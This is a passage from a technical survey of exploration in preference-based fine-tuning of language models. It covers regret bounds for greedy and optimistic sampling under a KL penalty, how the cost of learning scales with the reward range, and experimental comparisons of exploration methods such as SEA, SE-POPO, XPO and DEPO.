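Since s averages ½ over this range, the loss equals η/2 times the variance of the reward error under some policy between the target and the current one. The loss has no term proportional to Δ because π_β maximizes the objective, so the slope there is zero.

In the kettle example with answers A and B and β = 1, the true reward of B is 1. If the fitted reward is 0.9, the policy gives B 38% of the time instead of 40%, and the loss is 0.0012. If the fitted reward is 0.8, the loss is 0.0047, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Without a penalty, a small error can change which answer ranks first, and the loss is then the whole gap between the two answers' true rewards.

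### From squared errors to log T

A maximum-likelihood fit can't be badly wrong about the kinds of pairs that people have already compared. If the true reward is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the fit's expected squared errors in the reward gap, summed over all earlier rounds, are at most a constant times log(NT/δ). In round t, the average over the t − 1 earlier rounds is therefore at most that bound divided by t − 1.

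This average concerns pairs that earlier policies produced. But for rewards between 0 and 1, every policy stays within a factor e^η of the reference policy, so any two policies are within e^(2η) of each other. An error on the answers that matter now must also have shown up in the earlier data, apart from this factor. The expected squared error in round t is thus at most about

e^(2η)·log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).

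The sum of 1/(t − 1) over all rounds is about log T. Multiplying by η gives

regret ≤ constant × η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

Wang, Hong and Wang published this bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* in September 2026. Its growth is closer to (log T)², because T also appears in the last factor. Wu and colleagues had proved logarithmic regret for the same algorithm in 2025, a rate that Zhao and colleagues had reached with optimism and numerical rewards. The bound in Wu and colleagues' paper is of order η·e^(2η)·d·log(NT/δ), where d is the eluder dimension. The main statement of their theorem shows only e^η, but the full proof gives e^(2η). Both their paper and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* also cover preferences without a hidden reward.

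The newer proof doesn't need the eluder dimension, because each round's answers come from nearly the same distribution as those in previous rounds. The difference is large in the earlier example with one good answer among a million, where the eluder dimension is about a million.

Greedy sampling may never find that answer, though. With η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the target policy gives the good answer only 2.7 times in a million. A learner that never finds it incurs 0.0000007 per round in KL-regularized regret and almost 1 per round in ordinary regret. The bound is low because the target policy rarely gives the good answer. η would have to be about 13.8 for the target policy to give it half the time, and e^(2η) would then be about 10^12.

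The same quadratic loss also helps when the data are fixed. Wu and colleagues show that greedy fitting then needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, instead of the usual 1/ε², to come within ε of the target's objective. With ε = 0.01, η = 1, 1,000 possible rewards, comparisons drawn from the reference policy and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 119,000 comparisons.

### Why the √T lower bounds still hold

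The usual proof of the √T lower bound for ordinary regret uses K answers whose rewards differ by only Δ, about √(K/T), too little to detect in T rounds. Regret is measured against always giving the best answer, so a learner that picks the wrong one loses Δ per round, or about √(KT) in total.

With a KL penalty, the target is a mixture of answers, so a learner that misjudges Δ gets the proportions only slightly wrong and loses at most about ηΔ² per round. For four answers and a million rounds, Δ is 0.002. The total ordinary loss is then about 2,000, while the total KL-regularized loss with η = 10 is at most about 40.

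Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out exactly when the change happens for K answers with numerical rewards and no prompts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is

- about ηK·log T if η is below √(T/K), and
- about √(KT) if η is above it.

For four answers and a million rounds, the change comes at η = 500. In simulations of this size, the worst-case regret without a penalty grew like √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, most of all for small η. Ji and colleagues' bound has no factor e^(2η), but their algorithm is optimistic, so their results describe the difficulty of the problem and not the performance of greedy sampling.

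A large η brings the ordinary reward of π_β close to the best possible, but it also makes the constant in the logarithmic greedy bound very large. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer with probability p. Always giving that answer would incur a KL penalty of log(1/p)/η, and π_β does at least as well on the full objective, so its ordinary reward is at most log(1/p)/η below the best. If p is 20%, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 by this argument requires η to be about 16. The factor e^(2η) in the greedy bound is then about 10^14.

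### When only the top answer counts

Kang proves two results for temperature-zero regret, which counts only the top-ranked answer. Online, the total regret is bounded by a constant. With a fixed data set drawn from the reference policy, the loss falls exponentially.

The theorems assume that the class of possible rewards contains the truth and meets two further conditions:

- **Compactness.** For any tolerance, a finite number of rewards in the class approximates all the others, uniformly over prompts and over the answers that the reference policy can give. The class also contains its limits, and each reward varies continuously with the answer, which is automatic for discrete text.
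- **Margin.** For every reward in the class, and not just the true one, the best answer leads all the others by at least a fixed amount Δ_min on almost every prompt.

Two rewards that differ by less than Δ_min/2 everywhere must rank the same answers first. By compactness, there are then only finitely many different sets of top answers, so a fitted reward has either no loss or at least some fixed minimum loss. If it has a loss, it predicts the votes worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount γ per comparison. The chance that such a reward fits n votes best is at most a constant times e^(−cn). Online, the bound on the policy ratio keeps every round informative, so the chance of a wrong fit again falls exponentially, and the expected losses form a geometric series with a finite sum.

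The exponential rate can be extremely slow. For pairs of answers, Kang's formula for the rate is c = γ²/(128·(log 2 + 2B)²). With γ = 0.01 and B = 1, halving the bound on the loss takes about 6.4 million comparisons. In the online setting, the bound on total regret also contains the factor e^(8ηB). This factor is about 3,000 when η = B = 1, and it grows much faster with η than the bound on KL-regularized regret does.

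The margin condition also excludes most reward models in use. If the weights of a linear reward can vary continuously, and two choices of weights favour different answers to the same prompt, then some weights in between make two answers tie for best. The class can therefore meet the condition only if all its rewards already agree on the best answers, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is informative for a finite list of clearly different rewards, but not for a neural network with adjustable weights.

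Kang's simulations suggest that the pattern can appear without these conditions. They use six answers and a linear reward class that violates the margin condition because it includes a reward function that is zero for every answer. With η at 1, 2 or 3, the loss of the top-ranked answer fell almost to zero well before round 100, and the total loss levelled off. But the problem was easy, because Kang went through 47 randomly generated problems to find one in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, and its average lead there was 1.9. With fixed data sets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the losses better than one proportional to 1/n.

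The next table compares the results, without constants. It also includes Saha's lower bound for linear rewards, which concerns ordinary regret.

| Result | Loss counted | Total over T rounds | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | KL-regularized, first answer only | η·e^(2η)·d·log(NT), d the eluder dimension | greedy |
| Wang and colleagues | KL-regularized, first answer only | η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT) | greedy |
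| Ji and colleagues | KL-regularized, numerical rewards | ηK·(log T)², or √(KT) for large η | optimistic |
| Kang | reward of the top-ranked answer | constant | greedy |
| Saha | ordinary reward of both answers | at least √(dT), d the number of features | any |

The bounds for greedy sampling don't contradict Saha's, since none of them counts the ordinary reward of both answers that users see.

### How strong the penalty has to be

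The KL penalty provides exponentially less exploration as η grows. The second column below shows how rare an answer can become if the reference policy gives it 20% of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| η (β) | Lowest possible probability | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 0.084 | 7.4 |
| 3 (0.33) | 0.012 | 403 |
| 10 (0.1) | 0.00001 | 5 × 10^8 |
| 50 (0.02) | 5 × 10^−23 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 100 (0.01) | 9 × 10^−45 | 7 × 10^86 |

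OpenAI trained InstructGPT with β near 0.01 to 0.02, so η was between 50 and 100. At these values, the theorems guarantee nothing for any number of comparisons people could make. If rewards span more than one unit, the exponents grow in proportion to that range.

The constants are a problem even with a strong penalty. Wang and colleagues give explicit constants for numerical rewards. With η = 1, 1,000 possible rewards and a 5% chance of failure, their bound for a million rounds is about 410,000. A greedy policy could lose at most 0.5 per round, or 500,000 in total. At η = 2, the bound is six times the largest possible loss.

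Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic algorithm with regret of order ηd or √(dT), whichever is lower, where d is the eluder dimension. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the greedy bound is lower than this if d is above about 100 at η = 1, or above about 5,600 at η = 3. At η = 10, the greedy bound is far larger than any possible loss.

Simulations show a similar change. Wang and colleagues ran greedy and optimistic learners for 5,000 rounds on a small problem with three prompts, three answers and numerical rewards, with η between 0.5 and 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, and optimism had lower regret once η was large. On problems with pairwise votes and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. They used fairly small bonuses, which may be why optimism added so little regret.

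### When the reference policy already gives good answers

The exponential factors come from upper bounds, so greedy sampling may do far better than they suggest. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra dependence on η is fundamental. For their algorithm, the factor e^(2η) is larger than necessary. The second answer in every comparison comes from the reference policy, so the votes always measure how the reward error varies among that policy's answers. The proof therefore only needs to compare later policies with the reference policy, not with one another. This replaces e^(2η) with M, the largest probability ratio between a policy that greedy sampling can produce and the reference policy.

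M is at most e^η. It is also at most 1/p if the reference policy gives every answer with probability at least p, since no probability can exceed 1. For example, if the reference policy gives each of five answers with probability 20%, M is at most 5 even when η is 100.

A language model produces any particular long text with tiny probability, but the argument also works for kinds of answers. Suppose the reward depends only on the descaling method, and the reference policy uses each method in at least 5% of its answers. Then M is at most 20, however many ways there are to word the instructions. If fine-tuning has already taught the model to give good answers fairly often, preference training mostly has to make them more common, and greedy sampling collects the votes needed for this without a bonus.

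This version of greedy sampling does explore, through the reference policy's answers, but its regret doesn't count those answers. When both answers come from the current policy, as in online DPO, the reference policy no longer guarantees informative pairs. If η is large, a few votes that happen to go against a good answer can then make it so rare that people never see it again.

Sampling both answers from the current policy also has an advantage, because each batch improves the coverage of the next. Kim and colleagues measure the distance ρ between the policy's weights and those of the target, and show that coverage falls short by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). This factor is 403 at a distance of 3, 7.4 at a distance of 1 and 1.2 at a distance of 0.1. They add that the real factor may grow only polynomially with ρ. The first batch must still be large enough for the initial distance, which grows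 in proportion to η.

Some exponential dependence on η is unavoidable if the reference policy almost never gives the better answer. In the two-answer example of Xie and colleagues, online DPO can fail for ½·e^(η/8) rounds when β is below about 0.087. That is about 134,000 rounds at η = 100 but only about 260 at η = 50. Because a delay of 260 rounds is trivial and an upper bound with a factor of 10^43 is useless, the theory leaves almost completely open how much greedy sampling loses at realistic values of η.

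Such a reference policy is unlikely for an ordinary question about kettles, where a fine-tuned model can already produce several sensible replies. The problem is much more likely when developers want something new from the model. Xie and colleagues give the example of novel, correct proofs, which a model is unlikely to write by chance.

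## Does the cost of learning grow exponentially with the range of rewards?

Regret bounds for Bradley–Terry comparisons usually contain some power of the inverse slope κ, which is about e^(R_max). Xie and colleagues, whose bound for XPO contains e^(2R_max), asked whether any efficient algorithm could avoid this exponential factor. Large reward ranges are common, and Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where people almost always pick the right response. If a right answer beats a wrong one 99.995% of the time, the range is about 10 and κ is about 22,000. Later work suggests that the difficulty of learning depends mostly on which pairs the learner asks people to compare.

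### A weak opponent hides the difference between good answers

Suppose two answers have rewards 5 and 6, and the learner compares each of them with an answer of reward 0. The better one wins 99.75% of its comparisons and the other 99.33%, a difference of 0.00422. If people judge each answer n times, the standard error of the measured difference is

√((0.9933 × 0.0067 + 0.9975 × 0.0025)/n) = 0.0955/√n.

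For the difference to equal z standard errors, n must be z²(0.0955/0.00422)², or 512z², for each answer, which makes about 1,020z² comparisons in total. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 73.1% of the time, which is 0.231 above an even split. The standard error is 0.443/√n, so 3.7z² comparisons are enough. With z = 2, the direct method takes about 15 comparisons and the indirect one about 4,100.

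A better opponent reduces the cost:

| Reward of the opponent | Comparisons needed, divided by z² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 145 |
| 4 | 27 |
| no third answer (direct comparison) | 3.7 |

When an answer's reward is far from its opponent's, each extra unit of difference multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e. Telling apart answers with rewards of 10 and 11 by comparing each with an answer of reward 0 would take about 151,000z² comparisons. Chen and colleagues argue that this exponential growth is a weakness of algorithms that take the second answer from a poor policy, and not only of the proofs.

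When there are few candidate answers, older algorithms already avoid the factor κ. Suppose the best answer beats a shown answer with probability ½ + m. Because σ flattens as the reward gap grows, the gap is at most m·R_max/(σ(R_max) − ½), which is about 20m for a range of 10. Regret in reward is therefore at most about 2R_max times regret in win probability, as measured by m. Saha and Krishnamurthy's MinMaxDB has regret in win probability with no factor κ, so its regret in reward is at most of order R_max√(KT log N) for K answers per prompt and N candidate functions. The dispute is about cases where K is too large for this bound to help.

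### Two ways to get stuck

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some optimistic algorithms suffer exponential delays. They use two examples with three answers and no prompts, and measure each policy's shortfall on the KL-regularized objective.

In the first example, VPO takes both answers from the current policy and adds a bonus for outperforming a calibration policy. Answer G has reward 1, while P and Q have reward 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and the calibration policy gives G more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include G. The vote then puts no limit on G's reward, and the learner gets the largest bonus by assuming that G has reward 0 and that P or Q has the maximum allowed reward, R_max. Its next policy gives G with probability at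 most 1/(2 + e^(R_max/β)). People therefore compare P and Q again, which reveals nothing about G.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that probability is 0.0045%. By the theorem, with probability at least 16%, every policy from round 2 to round 11,013 falls short by at least ½, whatever the weight on the bonus. The delay comes from the small β, not from the flat slope of σ, since the true rewards differ by only 1. The factor e^(2η) in the bounds for greedy sampling also comes from the small β.

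In the second example, the slope is the problem. The learner draws one answer from its current policy and the other from the reference policy, as XPO does. The three answers have rewards R_max, R_max − 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each of the two good ones with probability 1/L. If β is at most 1 and L is between 4 and e^(R_max/β), then with probability at least 1/64, all the learner's policies fall short by at least 0.01 for the first min(L, e^(R_max)/2) rounds. For R_max = 10 and L = 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds.

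In such a run, the opponent is always the worst answer and always loses. The fit gives both good answers the maximum reward, so the policy gives them equally often. With β = 0.1, the regret is about 0.93 a round, far more than the 0.01 in the theorem. The exploration bonus can't help, because the comparisons that would distinguish the two good answers never take place.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

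In each round, Li and Yan's algorithm compares an answer from the newest policy with one from the previous policy. It then uses the newest policy as the calibration policy for the next update.

Suppose the newest policy in the first example gives only P and Q. The optimistic learner looks for plausible rewards under which some policy would beat P and Q by a wide margin, and G is excellent under those rewards. The next policy gives G, and people compare it with P or Q. In the second example, the two most recent policies soon both give good answers, so people compare good answers with each other.

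For A answers and β = 0, regret over T rounds is of order (A^(3/2)·R_max^(3/2) + A²·R_max)√T, ignoring logarithms, and even the smaller terms have no factor exponential in R_max. For β above 0, regret grows with T as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). At a million rounds, this expression is about 1,070 for β = 0.02, 1,390 for β = 0.1 and 10,000 for β = 1, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The result for positive β needs an assumption about the reference policy. Whenever one answer's reward exceeds another's by at least log τ, the reference policy must give the better answer at least 1/L times as often as the worse one. The bound is then

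(τ + L^β·T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, R_max and log T.

In the second example L is about 10,000, so with β = 0.1 the factor L^β is only 2.5. Li and Yan correctly describe their bound as polynomial in all the parameters, but these include L and τ, which can both grow exponentially with R_max.

With a fixed KL penalty, some exponential dependence on the range of rewards is unavoidable. Suppose there are two answers, β = 1, and the reference policy gives the better answer 0.0045% of the time. The target policy then gives the better answer half the time if the reward gap is 10, and 73% of the time if it is 11. Telling these two cases apart by even one standard error takes about 55,000 comparisons, because there is no third answer with an intermediate reward to compare against. Until then, any policy loses at least about 0.03 per round in one of the two cases. The bound allows for this,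 since L^β is about 22,000 here. Ordinary regret avoids the difficulty because the learner only has to know which answer is better, and one or two comparisons will show that.

Li and Yan conjecture, but don't prove, that for a fixed β, regret must grow faster than √T if the exponential factors are removed. Their analysis covers only a short list of answers without prompts and treats each pair separately, so it doesn't show how a language model could generalize from one text to another.

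### Raising the opponent in stages

SE-POPO, which Chen and colleagues published earlier in 2025, keeps the same opponent for many rounds before replacing it with a better one. Within a stage, the learner picks the reward r that maximizes

ℓ(r) + α·G(r),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and G(r) is the probability, according to r, that the best policy for r beats the opponent. VPO and XPO use a predicted reward in place of this win probability. In terms of the policy, the bonus is the average of σ(implied reward of the policy's answer − implied reward of the opponent's answer). The published code leaves out the policy's own answer, because sampling new answers during training is slow, and so only pushes down the probability of the opponent's answers. This changes the bonus by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between the best policy for r and the reference policy.

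After T rounds, preference regret against a fixed opponent is of order √(dT), ignoring logarithms and a term that grows with β. Regret in reward can still be exponentially larger, unless the opponent is good enough. A lemma makes this precise. If the learner's answer is at most 1 better than the opponent's, then

r(a_best) − r(a) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(a_best beats c) − P(a beats c)],

where a is the learner's answer and c the opponent's.

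Let Δ be the difference in reward between the best answer and a. If Δ is at most 1, the reward gaps between each of these answers and the opponent lie between −1 and 2, where σ has a slope of at least 0.105, so their win probabilities differ by at least 0.105Δ. If Δ is more than 1, the win probabilities differ by at least σ(2) − σ(1), or about 0.15, while Δ can't exceed R_max. In both cases a factor of 10·R_max would be enough.

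The first opponent is the reference policy, which may be much worse than the best policy. Suppose the opponent's answers have reward 0 and the best answer has reward 10. The best answer nearly always wins, so a learner whose win rate is within 0.1 of the best answer's wins at least about 90% of the time. If the learner's answers all have the same reward, that reward is at least about 2.2. The learner's policy becomes the next opponent, and the same argument applies. Each stage raises the opponent's reward by at least 1, so after about R_max stages it is within 1 of the best answer's reward, where the lemma applies.

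A stage can fail on some prompts. With T comparisons per stage, the share of new failures is about R_max√(d/T). Over R_max stages they add up to R_max²√(d/T), and each can cost R_max in reward, for a total loss of about R_max³√(d/T). Reducing this to ε takes about dR_max⁶/ε² comparisons per stage, and the total is

d·R_max⁷/ε²,

ignoring the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. For R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000. Solving XPO's bound for T gives a factor of e^(4R_max), which is about 490 million. But with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, SE-POPO's formula still asks for 78 million comparisons. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, not the answers people see during training.

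One of the theorem's two restrictive assumptions is that the probability that a beats b is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two answers, and also follows the Bradley–Terry model. Linear rewards don't generally satisfy this with a small d, because σ is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other classes with a more general measure of complexity. Under Bradley–Terry, that measure may grow with κ, as the eluder dimension in *Human-in-the-loop* can, so the exponential factor may return.

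The other assumption is that β shrinks faster than 1/√T. With a million comparisons per stage, β must be well below 0.001, which is less than a tenth of the value used for InstructGPT. The KL divergence from the best policy to the reference policy must also be moderate. If the best response is a single text of 500 tokens, and the reference policy writes each token with probability ½, the divergence is 347.

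### Why good pairs are informative pairs

The same exponential factor appeared in earlier work on logistic bandits, where the learner picks one option at a time and sees a success with probability σ(θ·φ) or a failure otherwise. Zhang and colleagues report that Faury and colleagues reduced the regret to about d√T + κd² in 2020 by weighting each observation by the slope of σ there, instead of assuming the smallest slope everywhere. The factor κ then affects only a term that grows at most logarithmically with T. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes reached about d√(sT) + κ in 2021, where s is the slope at the best option. Both papers measure regret in success probability.

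In a dueling bandit, the best pair is two copies of the best answer. Their reward gap is zero, where σ is steepest. If both answers shown are nearly as good as the best, the gap between them is small and the vote is informative. Votes are therefore nearly certain only in rounds where at least one answer is bad. Under weak regret and other measures that ignore the second answer, showing an excellent answer with a terrible one adds no regret, even though the vote provides little information.

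Two papers from September 2026 use this fact for general classes of rewards. GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, shows the pair (a, b) that maximizes

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b),

where r̂ is the fitted reward and ω is the largest disagreement between plausible rewards about the gap. The proof first shows that the average loss in a round is at most ω(a, b). The gap between a and b is at most twice that loss, so the slope at the shown pair is at least ¼ minus half the loss. Rounds with small losses therefore have a slope near ¼, and their total doesn't involve κ. In the other rounds the proof has to divide by the smallest slope, but the squared uncertainties add up to only a limited total. The regret is of order

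√(D·log N·T) + κD²·log N,

ignoring logarithms of T, where N is the size of the class.

D is a new version of the eluder dimension. A pair counts as a surprise if some reward predicts the earlier votes almost as well as the truth does, yet its squared error on the new gap, multiplied by the slope there, is large. A new version was needed because, as Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension*, an eluder dimension based on excess prediction loss must grow exponentially with the range for logistic models. But the exponent is at most 1/4,300 of the range, so this growth matters only in principle. For linear rewards D is about d, which gives GINOP a regret of d√T + κd³. The first term matches a known lower bound.

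SI-CDB, by Zhang and colleagues, first picks the answer a with the highest fitted reward. It then picks the second answer b, together with a plausible reward r, to maximize

r̂(b) + 2[(r(b) − r(a)) − (r̂(b) − r̂(a))].

The bracket is the amount by which b could do better against a than the fit predicts. With linear rewards and an ellipsoid of plausible weights, this is almost the rule that CoLSTIM uses to choose a challenger. The improvement comes mainly from defining plausibility by the likelihood, which automatically gives more weight to votes where σ is steep, and from a more careful proof. For linear rewards the regret is of order

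d√(R_max·T) + (d·R_max·κ)².

The terms that don't grow with √T are still very large. With d = 10 and R_max = 10, they are about 22 million for GINOP and 5 × 10^12 for SI-CDB, ignoring constants. No learner can lose more than 10 per round on average, so GINOP's bound is informative only after about 2.2 million rounds. The older bound, κd√T, becomes informative after about 485 million rounds, and SI-CDB's after hundreds of billions. For linear rewards, SI-CDB's bound therefore improves on the older one only at extremely long horizons.

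Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct rewards. This is true of the leading term of the regret bound, but with these numbers it becomes the larger term only after about 5 × 10^12 rounds. The bounds may be very pessimistic. In the paper's simulations with 30 options, 10 features and only 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair, CoLSTIM and Feel-Good Thompson Sampling.

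### A disputed proof and its successor

SI-CDB's analysis builds on a framework by Bakhtiari and colleagues. Ben Yahmed and colleagues say this framework gives a vacuous bound for generalized linear models (linear models with a link function). The framework counts surprises only among models close to the truth, meaning accurate to within a constant on every action. It adds to the regret the number of rounds in which the learner's optimistic model isn't close. But the paper then bounds a smaller number, the rounds in which the model is inaccurate on the action the learner chose.

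The two numbers can be very different. A chatbot that has rightly stopped recommending a wire brush may never learn whether that answer's reward is −5 or −8. Its model then stays outside the neighbourhood of the truth forever, even though it correctly predicts the reward of every answer the chatbot still gives. The number the theorem depends on can therefore grow in proportion to T, so the objection is sound. The 2026 version of *Eluder dimension* thanks Abeille, one of GINOP's designers, for pointing out a serious error in an earlier version. The 2026 version's theorem for reinforcement learning restricts the size of the surprises instead of confining the models to a neighbourhood.

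Zhang and colleagues use this restriction on size, but the objection doesn't apply to their proof. They divide the rounds according to the error on the pair that people compared. If the error is at most u, the loss is at most 3u and all the relevant gaps are at most 4u, so the slope is at least σ′(4u). If the error is larger, the model predicted that vote noticeably worse than the true rewards would have, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen to a model that fits the past votes. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate on pairs that the learner didn't show. Both papers also rely on an undisputed concentration bound from *Eluder dimension*.

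The repair loosens the bound for linear rewards. To show that the restricted dimension is about d, Zhang and colleagues need the model to be accurate on every pair in a sequence of surprises, which they can guarantee only for very small surprises. They therefore set u to 1/√κ, or 0.0067 for a range of 10. Many more rounds then count as having a large error, and the limit on their number grows with κ² instead of κ. GINOP's definition works for surprises of any size when rewards are linear, so its limit grows only with κ.

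Neither paper shows that its dimension is small for neural networks. If it grows exponentially with the range, so does the leading term.

### What is settled in each setting

| Setting | Loss | Exponential dependence on the reward range |
|---|---|---|
| Few answers, no KL penalty | reward of both answers | avoidable |
| Few answers, fixed KL penalty | KL-regularized | unavoidable if the reference policy almost never gives much better answers |
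| Linear rewards, any number of answers | reward of both answers | absent from the leading term, but present in a lower-order term |
| General reward classes | reward of both answers | the same, if the new dimensions are small |
| Win probabilities linear in d features, tiny β | reward of the final policy | avoidable, with R_max⁷ in its place |

For linear rewards, it is still an open question whether the lower-order term must contain κ. Neither Ben Yahmed and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues prove that it must. For a range of 10, the guarantee begins after either thousands or millions of comparisons, depending on this term.

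## Does deliberate exploration help in language-model experiments?

Theory does not settle how well greedy sampling works at the KL weights developers use, so the evidence has to come largely from experiments. Online training has an advantage over training on a fixed data set (offline training), even with greedy sampling. To show that deliberate exploration helps, an experiment must therefore compare it with online training on random pairs of the model's answers, not just with offline training.

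Some experimenters explore by adding a bonus to the training objective, as in XPO and SE-POPO. Others have the model write several answers to each prompt and then choose which two to compare. So far, bonuses have brought mostly small gains, while the results of choosing pairs range from a large gain to a loss.

### Choosing pairs with an ensemble of reward models

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and three colleagues chose pairs of answers by double Thompson sampling. This improved the reward model considerably, but they never updated the language model, so all the answers came from the same policy.

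*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to a language model that learns as the votes arrive. Its algorithm, SEA, trains an ensemble of small networks on the same votes, starting each from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of evidence and differ elsewhere. For each prompt, SEA draws one network at random and picks the answer that network ranks highest. It pairs this with the answer for which the networks' predictions of the vote vary most. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA had a higher win rate than online training on random pairs at every size. The paper reports two to five times better sample efficiency, although part of the gain comes from extra training pairs that the ensemble labels.

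A team at Google DeepMind reports a much larger gain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, with one vote per prompt. They compared four learners:

- Offline RLHF collects all its votes on answers from the original model, then fits a reward model and trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF retrains both models after every 25,600 votes and collects the next votes on answers from the latest policy.
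- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 votes. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the learner asks for a vote on two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but asks about the most uncertain pair among the 16 answers.

The exploring learner measures uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small networks added to its reward model. Each network predicts the probability that one answer beats another, and the learner picks the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so the learner would have learned almost nothing from a vote between them. Random selection wastes some votes on such near-duplicates.

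With fewer than 20,000 votes, the exploring learner matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Choosing pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF. The online learners also train the policy differently. They mostly use the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the 16, while the offline learner uses random pairs. They also add a small positive constant to every training signal, because performance otherwise collapsed after a time. The test of exploration is therefore the comparison between the two online learners, but Asghari and colleagues only plot their results and give no figure for the gap.

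This experiment used simulated votes. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices gave each answer a reward, and a random draw with the Bradley–Terry probability decided the winner. The votes therefore follow a single hidden reward exactly, which matches the assumption behind the learning algorithm. The reward model is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, which makes the task harder and more realistic. But the same simulator also calculated the final win rates, so the test can't detect answers that win by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

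Asghari and colleagues also project that a million votes with exploration would match a billion votes offline, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate after n votes = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

with separate values of a and b for each learner. On such curves, the number of offline votes that would match n votes with exploration grows as a power of n. Going from a match of 20,000 with 200,000 to a match of a million with a billion requires a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the gain at a million votes would be about 230. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 votes, so the projection extends them by a factor of 5,000.

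The online learners use more computation to save votes. They generate about 32 answers per vote, including those used only to train the policy. The extra computation is worthwhile when votes are expensive, for example when they require a doctor's time.

### What exploration bonuses add

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and online DPO on Llama-3-8B over three rounds of training, in which a reward model provided the preference labels. The first row below gives win rates, as judged by that reward model, on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. AlpacaEval is a public benchmark with a different judge, and the version used here corrects for the advantage of long answers.

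| After three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on new prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The bonuses added at most one percentage point to the win rate under the training judge, but up to four points to the AlpacaEval score, which uses a different judge. Chen and colleagues put more weight on tests with the training judge, because in practice the same people would provide the votes for both training and evaluation. But in these experiments a reward model stands in for people, and a policy can learn its quirks, so the AlpacaEval result is better evidence that the bonuses helped. Both bonuses also made answers about 4% longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the term that lowers the probability of the opponent's answers.

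They also tested the effect of the opponent, using DPO without a bonus. According to the text, rewards changed little between the second and third rounds when one answer came from the reference policy, and much more when both came from the current policy. The sampler table shows the reverse, with third-round rewards of −0.02 when one answer came from the reference policy and −2.63 when both came from the current policy. These two entries are almost certainly swapped, since the main results give −0.02 for ordinary online DPO. With the entries swapped back, the average reward rises from −3.35 to −0.02 with two current answers, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with a reference answer in each pair. The choice of opponent therefore changed the third-round reward by 2.6, while SE-POPO's bonus added only about 0.6 to DPO's reward on the same prompts. This fits the theory that votes against a weak opponent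 carry little information.

Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO, which bases its bonus on past comparisons, with the same model and reward model. After three rounds, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% and an AlpacaEval score of 41.6, compared with 72.5% and 36.1 for DPO. The win rates of DPO, XPO and SE-POPO's bonus lie within the reported errors of one another.

This is probably not an independent replication of the SE-POPO results. The paper's AlpacaEval scores for the three older methods (36.14, 38.23 and 40.13) are each within 0.04 of those Chen and colleagues published, although the reported errors are about 0.6. It is also hard to explain why DEPO did worse with a weak bonus than DPO did with none. When Zhang and colleagues made DEPO's bonus ten times weaker, the training judge's average reward on new prompts fell to −3.89, compared with −2.36 for DPO. Either a weak bonus does harm that a stronger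 one reverses, or results vary between runs by more than the reported errors.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with votes based on which program passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO. XPO and SE-POPO's bonus improved on DPO by less than one percentage point. The test is valuable because the votes don't depend on a reward model, but the paper gives no error estimates for it.

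Li and colleagues compared several bonuses on a Mistral model, with another reward model as the voter. Win rates were 78.4% for online DPO, 77.6% for SELM, 78.6% for VPO, 79.7% for XPO, and between 79.7% and 81.0% for the general exploratory bonus, depending on its formula. The general bonus also increased exploration, since it led the model to give more answers that the reference policy rarely gives. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* found less benefit from XPO, which did slightly better than random pairs with the smallest Pythia model but worse with the larger ones.

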